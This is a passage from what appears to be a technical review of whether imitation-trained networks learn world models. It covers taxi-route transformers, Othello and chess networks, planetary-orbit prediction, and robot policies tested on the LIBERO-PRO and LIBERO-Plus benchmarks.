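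| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path test routes have about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would include at least one detour. About a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a route fail.

This resembles the push in the grey-key room, except that here the network could detect the change, because the replacement turn becomes part of its history. But shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so the first network was never trained to continue after one.

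The random-walk network performed far better. Even when the replacement was always the turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, it completed 93% of routes with detours at half the turns and 51% with detours at three-quarters of them.

The variety of the routes seems a better explanation for this advantage than more training. Both networks had 1.5 billion parameters, and the noisy-path network processed more tokens in total, with five passes over 1.7 billion tokens against the random-walk network's single pass over 4.7 billion. The noisy-path network still failed almost every route at 10% detours.

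### Expert and random Othello games

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's moves, the random-game network still produced a valid game 97% of the time, compared with only 5% for the championship network.

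Part of the gap may come from the much smaller number of championship games. The cut-off also puts a network trained on expert play at a disadvantage, because such a network should give a legal but terrible move a very low probability. If that probability is just above 0.01 after one opening and just below it after another, the pair fails the compression test even if the network represents the same board in both cases. The detour results don't depend on the cut-off, so they are better evidence that the championship network modelled the game poorly outside expert play.

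Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression. Given two sets of clues with the same meaning, it often judged a new clue possible after one set and impossible after the other. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence about current models.

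### Chess networks and hostile opponents

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a test that needs no cut-off. Let $W(s)$ be the legal moves after the history $s$, and $m(s)$ the single move the network chooses. The network is *sound* if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal history } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \varnothing$$

This is a weaker requirement than exact recovery, because the network only has to output a legal move each time, without having to account for every legal move.

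They trained 24 chess networks, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three sets contained random legal games, and three contained games played by people or chess engines. Some networks learned to predict the next move in the record, and others learned to predict all the legal moves. Half of each group also learned to output the board position. On new games, the networks trained on the largest sets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

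Balogh and Jelasity then played White against each network from 1,000 openings taken from its training games. White made only legal moves, and the network failed if it replied with an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. In the strongest attack, White chose the move that led the network to give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The table gives failure rates for two networks trained only to predict the next move.

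| How White chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own favourite legal move | 17% | 29% |
| A random legal move | 67% | 11% |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97% | just under 40% |

The first network made legal moves 99.86% of the time in new games. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games in which it had 50 moves. Against an opponent looking for its weak points, it failed almost every time, and none of the 24 networks was sound.

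Some of these failures are false predictions that the game has ended, which are less serious than illegal moves. Under the strongest attack, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 45% of games and wrongly predicted the end in 50%. When White played the moves that the human-trained network rated most likely, that network made an illegal move in only 3% of games and wrongly predicted the end in 21%. About 70% of the human games in its training data stopped early, mostly because someone resigned or the players agreed a draw, so the network may have been imitating those early endings.

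#### Failures beyond the training length

No training game was longer than 150 moves. Many networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point, especially those trained on large datasets to predict the full range of legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the networks don't use an abstract board representation independent of game length.

The failures may have a simpler cause. The GPT-2 architecture learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places it doesn't reach. A network could track the board well for 150 moves and then fail because the vectors for later places are untrained. But Balogh and Jelasity found similar failure rates in 24 more networks based on LLaMA, which encodes place in the sequence differently, so untrained vectors may not be the whole explanation.

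One network that learned the full range of legal moves from human games failed in 91% of games against random moves, but those games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening. Its overall failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in games of ordinary length.

#### Board probes and move choice

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether errors in a probe's reading of the board lead to illegal moves. In one attack, White chose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. The probe's errors increased, but the attack was sometimes less effective than playing the moves the network ranked highest. Training a network to output the board made the probe almost perfect on the larger datasets, but the network was hardly any sounder.

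When this attack produced an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the probe's board. For the human-trained network with board training, the move was legal on that board in only 2% of cases. So the network often contained the correct information when it produced an illegal move.

The two tasks also seemed to rely on separate directions in the network's activity. Balogh and Jelasity computed which change in the last layer would most improve the predicted move and which would most improve the probe's prediction of the board. On average, these directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.034. This is compatible with independence, but two random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about that size.

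All these probes read the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move. Earlier layers may have already used the board state, leaving a copy that is still readable in the last layer. In Othello-GPT, the edits that changed the predicted moves started in middle layers. The chess results therefore show that an accurate representation of the board in the last layer doesn't guarantee legal moves, but they don't establish that the network never used the board state.

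### Why training on human games can hide failures

In the chess table, the network trained on human games did better against most attacks than the one trained on random games, which seems to contradict the taxi and Othello results. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network trained on human games steers play towards familiar positions. It has learned to concentrate its probability on a few good moves, which are legal, so it can avoid most situations in which it would have to work out the rules from an unusual board.

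To check, they started games with random legal moves that were not in the training data. White's strongest attack then succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60, up from just under 40%. When White played at random, the failure rate rose from 11% to 50%. The network's rules evidently worked best on the kinds of positions people reach.

Even after 60 random moves, the network trained on human games failed less often under the strongest attack than the network trained on random games did from its own familiar openings. So chess doesn't show that random games always make a network safer. Random games do seem to teach more of the rules, because the moves that networks trained on them considered possible matched the legal moves more closely, while human games teach a network which moves to prefer. A soundness test checks only the preferred move, but compression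 and distinction tests check all the moves the network considers possible, so they can rank the same networks differently.

Expert demonstrations show an imitation model good actions but leave out most mistakes and the positions that follow them. Random actions reach many of those positions but don't show how to do the task well.

### Learning a new task from a hundred examples

A model of the state should also help with new tasks that depend on the state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based their "inductive bias probe" on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. The probe fine-tunes the whole network on a small dataset, rather than training a small classifier as its name might suggest, and examines how the network generalises.

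In one of their settings, an agent on a line of five cells moves left, moves right or stays put. The researchers give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 histories, each paired with the label of its final cell. If a history ending in cell 4 has label 1, a network that generalises by state should give label 1 to other histories ending in cell 4. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels.

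Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that history $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the fine-tuned network's label for it. The two scores are

$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$D = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ is high if the network treats histories with the same state alike, and $D$ is high if it treats different states differently. In the results below, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

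| Network | Line, $R$ | Line, $D$ | Othello, $R$ | Othello, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Before fine-tuning, the two networks trained on moves chose legal moves at least 99.6% of the time in both settings. On the line, the transformer did worse than the LSTM and the other recurrent-style networks. In Othello, training on moves didn't improve the transformer's $R$ and lowered its $D$.

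Networks were more likely to treat two different states alike if the same moves were legal in both. For the Othello transformer, $D$ was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced often had some discs wrong but the same legal moves as the true board.

Other results in the same paper suggest that these networks do have some model of the board. The researchers also fine-tuned the Othello transformer to predict which colour had more discs, which depends only on the board. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without pretraining. On two other questions about the distribution of discs, pretraining raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5% and from 96.7% to 99.6%. The network had therefore learned a good deal about the board that fine-tuning could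 use, even though the test with random labels hardly detects it.

A network can also compute its moves from the board but generalise from a hundred labels on some other basis. That would reconcile these weak scores with the 0.98 compression score of an Othello network trained on random games.

### Planets and the choice of inputs

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When they ran the search on the answers of a simple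 method that had access to the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the training set-up was largely to blame. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens with random starting codes, so it first had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly.

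They made three changes in a simpler version of the problem. They entered coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to past positions during training so that small prediction errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network received. Linear probes then gave the following results, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Past positions available | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the orbit |
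|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A little physics explains the difference. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where $r_t$ is now the planet's position at step $t$ and $a(r_t)$ is the acceleration due to gravity there. A network that receives only two positions needs something equivalent to the last term. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the past and extend the curve, as Johannes Kepler's description of orbits would suggest.

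The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so the most accurate network was not the one that represented force most clearly. If something knocked the planet off course, an ellipse fitted to the whole history would be wrong, but the force rule would work again as soon as both of the positions it uses came from after the knock. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise further, but their evidence comes from linear probes on ordinary orbits. They didn't fine-tune the new networks to predict forces, so it is unclear whether those networks would pass the original test.

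### The street map inside the taxi network

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives a more direct reply. It examines the internal activity of the taxi network trained on random walks and argues that the network has an accurate street map but sometimes fails to track its position on it.

They averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get a direction in activation space for each one. These directions let them identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes. Separate probes predicted which intersection a given turn would lead to, and were right for 89% of legal turns at intersections the probes hadn't been trained on.

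The researchers also edited the encoded position. In each case the taxi was one move from its destination, and they replaced its position with another intersection one move away in a different direction. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used a random intersection. So the network uses the encoded position to choose turns. It also encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this information, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

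Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to overlap between the network's codes for intersections. The codes for more than 4,500 intersections are directions that lie mostly in 244 dimensions, so many of them are similar. If the signal for the true position weakens, the code for another intersection can become stronger and favour a turn that doesn't exist at the true one. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, so many of these mistakes are harmless. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still have a separate code for each state.

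The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This situation made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Detours also put the taxi in this situation.

The compression failures have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection, and 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. In every pair, they could read the correct intersection after both histories. The network seems to have made its errors later, during long continuations. Moving the destination further away while keeping the histories fixed lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the position at the end of the histories was almost always readable.

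As a final check, the researchers strengthened the network's code for the correct intersection after every move. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%, but many failures remained. Either the edit was too weak to correct the network reliably, or something else also caused failures.

This defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest paths. The same method could identify only 13% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the ordinary shortest-path network, and 17% in the noisy one. Both networks encoded the direction of the destination, which may be how they produced good routes with such an incomplete map.

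### Changing the training objective

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) kept the random taxi routes but added a second prediction task. A small extra network had to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next turn. This encourages the transformer to keep what it needs from the past in a single state that it can update. They compared this method with ordinary training and with two methods that predict several turns ahead.

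| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns ahead, first method | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several turns ahead, second method | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next turn and next internal state | 0.71 | 95% |

The ordinary transformer already did better than the one Vafa and colleagues trained, which scored 0.50 and 74%. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes over the data instead of one, which may explain much of the difference. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports that predicting several turns at once improved compression and detour results, although its detours replaced only 1% of turns.

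Training choices can therefore improve the scores, but none of these networks recovered the street map exactly. It is also unclear how well the compression test predicts performance on detours, since the second method in the table had half the compression score of ordinary training but handled detours slightly better.

### How exact a model needs to be

The main objection to these tests is that they can count a network's approximate model as a failure. An imperfect model of Manhattan might still be useful, just as a street map with a few errors is.

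The compression test is strict because one rejected continuation out of 30 fails a pair. If each continuation independently has the same chance of rejection, a chance of only about 2.3% lowers the score to 0.50, since $0.977^{30} \approx 0.50$. Each continuation can contain dozens of turns, so the error rate per turn could be much lower.

The cut-off matters too. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests on smaller samples with different values:

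| Cut-off | Random walks, compression | Random walks, recall | Shortest paths, compression | Shortest paths, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

They concluded that every network had an incoherent model whatever the cut-off. That seems too harsh a verdict for the random-walk network, which does well on both measures at a cut-off of 0.0001. Together with the intervention results, this suggests that its model is good but imperfect and fails mainly on long, unusual routes. The objection doesn't apply to the shortest-path network, because no cut-off gives it a good result on both measures.

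Soundness in chess is even stricter, since one illegal move in any possible game disproves it. Few networks trained on a finite set of games are likely to pass, and most situations a policy will meet don't involve an opponent that searches its probabilities for weak points, so the failure rates are more useful than the pass-or-fail result. Against random moves, an unfamiliar start alone raised the failure rate from 11% to 50%, which is a serious weakness even if the network doesn't need to be perfect.

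An approximate standard would instead measure how quickly performance falls as situations move away from the training data. The theorem by Richens and colleagues has this form, because it guarantees a roughly correct model even if the agent fails at some fixed rate. By that standard, the detour test is probably the most informative of these experiments for imitation, because it requires the network only to complete a route after an unexpected turn, not to accept every legal turn. With detours at 10% of turns, the network trained on random walks still completed practically every route, while the one trained on perfect routes completed 8%.

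## Robot policies when the scene or the instruction changes

The taxi detours changed a route partway through, whereas the best-known tests of robot policies change the scene or the instruction before the run begins, then count how often the robot still completes the task. Most of these tests concern vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn by imitation. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objective. The policy learns to predict a short run of the demonstrator's next movements from the current camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, but not from anything earlier in the run. The tests therefore mainly measure grounding, not the ability to keep track of things that have gone out of sight.

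Researchers typically build a VLA from a model trained on images and text. They then train it on a large, mixed collection of robot recordings, and finally on demonstrations of the tasks they will test.

### The LIBERO tasks

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, and almost every recent paper on VLAs reports a LIBERO score. It has four suites of ten tasks, and *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) sets out how the tasks within each suite differ:

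- *Spatial*: the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one by its location, such as next to the cookie box. Each task has its own arrangement of objects.
- *Object*: the robot puts one named object, such as the alphabet soup, in a basket. Each task has its own scene.
- *Goal*: all ten tasks share one scene, and the instruction might be to open a drawer or to put the bowl on the stove.
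- *Long*: the tasks have several steps and take place in nine scenes, eight of which have only one task.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the LIBERO benchmark tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, surroundings and goal stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice.

A policy could therefore score above 90% by replaying memorised movements. It could store a few movements for each task, recognise the task from the scene or the instruction, and play back the movement that best fits the current image. Such a policy could pass nearly every run without finding the object that the instruction names, so the score would not distinguish it from a policy that does find the object.

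### Changing one thing at a time

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to distinguish between these possibilities. It changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings or the task. When the task changes, the scene stays familiar but the instruction is for a different goal.

The tests covered OpenVLA, an open-source model, and π0 and π0.5, two models from the company Physical Intelligence. All three were trained on LIBERO demonstrations, and OpenVLA had a separate version for each suite. The success rates in the table are averages over all 40 tasks, calculated from the figures on the benchmark's project page, *LIBERO PRO Webpage*.

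| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary LIBERO) | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects' colour, texture or size | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Wording | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 41% | 52% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | under 1% | 21% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes the contrast to whether the change requires a new movement. A policy can pass by repeating the old movement when only the colours or wording are new, but not when the object moves or the task changes.

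New surroundings don't require a new movement either, yet they caused many failures. In new surroundings, OpenVLA completed 97% of runs on Goal but none on Object. A policy that retrieves a movement by recognising the scene could fail this way, but so could one that searches for the object but can't distinguish it from an unfamiliar background.

The 21% for π0.5 is a real difference from the other two models, but its success varied widely between tasks. On Goal, where it did best, π0.5 averaged 38% after position changes. It completed four of the ten tasks in at least 88% of runs and the other six in none. On Object, it always succeeded with the barbecue sauce and never with seven of the other objects. A general ability to find moved objects would probably produce more even results. In some of the successful tasks, the old movement may still have worked after the change.

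Zhou and colleagues also varied how far the object was moved from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 always failed when it was moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 always failed beyond roughly 0.4. All three therefore tolerate some displacement, which fits a policy that adapts movements close to its demonstrations.

### Missing objects and nonsense instructions

The same paper also describes individual runs in which the robot was told to put the salad dressing in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they changed the instruction to "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm moved almost exactly as before and picked up the dressing.

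These runs show that the policy reaches for the object whether or not it is there. They are weaker evidence about what the policy can represent, because the demonstrations never show what to do when an object is missing or an instruction is meaningless. Even if the policy represented the bottle's absence, it would have no demonstrated action to choose. Moving objects or changing the task is a fairer test, since there is a correct action that the robot can physically carry out.

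A related test combined two familiar tasks. The policy could put the bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both in turn.

### Seven kinds of disturbance

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with a wider range of changes and turned these changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates for three of the ten models, along with Zhan and colleagues' results for π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT is a later variant of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method.

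| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 13.8% | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.0% | 31.9% | 71.8% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 58.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 85.0% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| Background | 34.8% | 81.4% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 68.9% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
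| All tasks | 15.6% | 53.6% | 69.6% | 81.4% |

The OpenVLA column isn't comparable with the one for LIBERO-PRO, since Fei and colleagues measured only 76.5% for OpenVLA on ordinary LIBERO.

π0.5 scores 85.5% when the layout changes here, but only 21% when objects change position in LIBERO-PRO. Much of the difference probably comes from what "layout" includes. Some of these tasks only add unrelated objects to the scene, while others move the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, extra objects hardly affected five of the models, but moving the target lowered success significantly.

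In another test, every camera image was black, and success fell almost to zero. So these policies, unlike the sequence table in the grey-key room, don't play back a stored sequence without using the images. But a policy that looks up its next movement from the current image would also fail this test, so the result doesn't rule out that kind of replay. When only the room camera was blacked out, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of runs using the camera on the robot's wrist.

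### When the scene identifies the task

In most of LIBERO, a policy could work out the task without reading the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *LangForce* by training a policy on all four suites without instructions. Zhan and colleagues took policies trained with normal instructions and replaced every test instruction with "do something". In each pair of figures below, the first is the success rate with normal instructions.

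| Suite | Trained without instructions | π0 told to "do something" | π0.5 told to "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% → 90.2% | 96.8% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 47.8% |
| Object | 98.8% → 99.6% | 98.8% → 43.4% | 98.4% → 56.2% |
| Long | 92.0% → 86.0% | 85.2% → 30.2% | 89.6% → 72.8% |
| Goal | 97.4% → 9.8% | 95.8% → 2.2% | 97.2% → 10.8% |

Goal stands out because its ten tasks share a scene. A policy that always carried out the same task would succeed in 10% of runs, and two of the three policies succeeded at about that rate.

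Lian and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(a; \ell \mid v) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

The information that the instruction $\ell$ adds about the demonstrator's action $a$, beyond what the images $v$ already reveal, is $I(a;\ell\mid v)$. It is at most $H(\ell\mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the policy has the images. On LIBERO-Object, each scene comes with one instruction, so both quantities are zero and a policy can match the demonstrations perfectly without the words. On LIBERO-Goal, ten equally common instructions share one scene, so $H(\ell\mid v) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and a policy has to use the words to do well.

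The problem also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions completed 44.6% of runs, while their policy with instructions completed 47.8%.

Success on Goal therefore shows that a policy uses its instruction, but not that it finds the objects. OpenVLA completed 98% of ordinary runs on Goal but none when the objects were moved or the task was changed. It apparently used the instruction to choose among ten learned movements, much as the corner rule uses the word "key" to choose a corner.

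VLAs do not always ignore language when the images alone are enough to identify the task. The images are enough on Object, yet replacing the instruction with "do something" cut π0.5's success rate from 98% to 56%.

Other models come close to ignoring their instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its score on Object stayed about the same. They report a significant drop only on Long, which is hard to reconcile with the table above. Without an instruction, no policy should do well on Goal unless something in the images identifies the task.

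A more direct test is to give the robot the instruction for one task in a scene that suggests another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that one type of policy carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials when only the words had identified the task in training, and in 0% when the layout had also identified it. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0% respectively, so the same network can use the instruction in one scene and ignore it in another.

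In the scenes where the layout identified the task, π0.5 followed the new instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time. Its success rate on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks was only 1%, so the size of the failure depends a good deal on the test.

Xie and Alanwar also tried the reverse, adding a visual tag that identified the task to every image during fine-tuning. The policy never learned to use the tag, because the words of the instruction already fitted the data. When two cues identify the task equally well, a policy may keep using the one it already relies on.

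### Robustness to rewording

The high scores for reworded instructions could mean that the policy understands different phrasings or that it doesn't need the words. Fei and colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the object named in the instruction, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, while keeping the scene the same. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. They concluded that the policies had seemed robust to rewording because they ignored the instruction.

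On Goal, a policy can't succeed by ignoring the instruction, so rewording is a better test there. Zhan and colleagues tried several kinds:

| Instruction on Goal | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Same words in random order | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Simple synonyms | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Objects described instead of named | 7.4% | 30.4% |

In the last row, the wine bottle was described as a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". The models didn't need the word order but did badly without the familiar names, which suggests they were matching key words. But the descriptions are clumsy, and some people might hesitate over them, so the last row doesn't test ordinary paraphrase.

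### Other reasons for a low score

All these VLAs were trained in their final stage on demonstrations of at most 40 LIBERO tasks, so their failures may reflect that narrow training more than a general weakness of VLAs. Fei and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, the new demonstrations contained the same kinds of change as the test, and the score for a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

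A low success rate can also result from imprecise movement. A robot that reaches for the right object and misses scores zero, just like one that heads for the wrong place. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) therefore gave separate points for choosing the right object, performing the right movement and finishing the task.

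In a test on a real robot, π0.5 had learned one movement for each of two objects, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. When the instruction swapped the movements, π0.5 usually went to the correct object but performed the movement it had learned with that object. Its average score fell from 95.8% to 38.2%. The policy that Emukpere and colleagues trained had the opposite problem, since it could still grasp but picked the wrong object, and a success rate alone would not distinguish the two failures.

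Poor grasping explains little of π0.5's trouble with moved objects. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the arm went in five Object tasks, and it reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 runs (21%). The success rate across the whole suite was 17%. If poor grasping were the main problem, the arm would have reached the object far more often than it completed the task.

LIBERO itself causes some failures. Tsagkas and colleagues note that several of its simulated objects don't look like the things they are named after. The "cream cheese", for example, is a plain blue box. A policy can learn that name from LIBERO's demonstrations, but knowing what real cream cheese looks like won't help it.

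### Separating the plan from the movement

w²VLA, a policy from Tsagkas and colleagues, splits an instruction into an object and a skill. One part of the network locates the object in the image, using a pretrained model that stays unchanged during training, and another part supplies the skill. When the instruction paired a familiar object with another object's movement, w²VLA scored 91.7% and π0.5 scored 38.2%. With distracting objects added, w²VLA was less reliable only because it sometimes missed the object and grasped at empty air. It didn't go for the wrong object, and it attempted the correct skill every time.

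They also trained w²VLA on demonstrations of all 40 LIBERO tasks. Because of the mislabelled objects, they gave it the true location of each object in the image. It scored 88.6% on LIBERO and 69.7% on LIBERO-Plus. Rewording the instructions had no effect, only because a separate language model converts each one into a standard command before the policy receives it. Moving the camera lowered its score by 79 points, even though it still had the right object's location. The policy had learned which movement goes with each place in the image, and that relationship holds only for the original camera position.

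*See Less, Specify More* (2026) gives a policy written guidance for its immediate next steps and limits how much of the image it can use. The policy did well on LIBERO-PRO's Goal and Object suites only when the guidance also preserved the overall goal. With guidance about the next step alone, it was weak on the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't identify the task.

### Reasoning models that control robots

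In 2026 researchers began to let general-purpose reasoning models control robots directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, writes out its reasoning and gives the gripper's next position and orientation. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. The model retains access to earlier rounds, so it can detect a failed grasp and try again.

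The model learned by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. It practised LIBERO's tasks in simulation and received a reward of 1 for each completed task and 0 otherwise. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

That is far below π0.5's 96.9%, but the order reverses when the task demands a new movement:

| LIBERO-PRO change | π0.5 | Qwen3.8-27B after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 95.8% | 73.3% |
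| Objects' appearance | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Objects' positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Task | 0.75% | 57.4% |

The reasoning model scored about 17 points lower than on ordinary LIBERO, both when objects moved and when the task changed. π0.5 lost 76 points when objects moved and 96 when the task changed. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees, the two models lost similar amounts.

Tang and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models as released, without LIBERO training. The table below compares the newest scores. The results for ABot-M0, a VLA, come from *RoboSeed* (2026). Zhan and colleagues' version of π0.5 adds reworded instructions during training and a correction that strengthens the instructions' effect.

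| System | Learned from LIBERO demonstrations? | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 96.9% | 81% to 86%, depending on the study |
| π0.5 with Zhan and colleagues' changes | Yes | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| ABot-M0 | Yes | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| w²VLA, given object locations | Yes | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after practice | No, from practice in LIBERO | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, longest reasoning | No | 80.6% | not reported |
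| GPT-6.1 Sol, longest reasoning | No | 76.2% | not reported |

Systems trained on LIBERO's demonstrations score highest on the standard LIBERO benchmark. Ranking by that score alone would put π0.5 well ahead of a model that is much better at following a new instruction in a familiar scene.

The comparison doesn't show that training on demonstrations caused π0.5's failures, because the reasoning model differs in several ways, any of which might explain its advantage. It is several times larger, reasons before each move, leaves the detailed motion to control software and learned from rewards. Reasoning clearly matters, since the model's LIBERO score fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when Tang and colleagues set it to reason briefly. The model had also trained in the same LIBERO scenes, so LIBERO-PRO tested it on new tasks and positions but not in an unfamiliar environment.

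There is also some evidence from a real robot. After further training on two tasks in a different simulator, the model completed 18 of 30 trials of those tasks on a two-armed robot it had never controlled, while the original Qwen model completed none.

Some of its remaining failures came from running out of space for its reasoning and images rather than from misunderstanding. This ended 19% of its runs on LIBERO Goal and 33% on LIBERO Long. Even on fast hardware, each round of reasoning takes about four seconds, and a simple task can need twenty rounds.

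## Tracing why a robot policy returns to the old place

π0.5's low LIBERO-PRO scores on moved objects could reflect poor grasping as well as a wrong choice of target, so Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed. They took the first step at which the policy's gripper command changed from open to closed, and credited it to the nearest object. A first close on the object named in the instruction counts as a reach.

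This measure separates the choice of destination from what happens afterwards. In one set of runs, a modified π0.5 reached the orange juice 50 times out of 50 but got it into the basket only 7 times. Someone who saw only the 14% success rate might wrongly conclude that the policy rarely finds the juice.

### Two shortcuts

In the demonstrations for LIBERO's Object suite, the object to pick up always lies in one of two places on the table. An object's training place is where it lay in its own demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues first swapped the object named in the instruction with another, without changing the instruction. Five of their six models closed the gripper at the named object's training place in 796 of 800 runs, and never on the object itself. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 runs and reached the moved object in 42.

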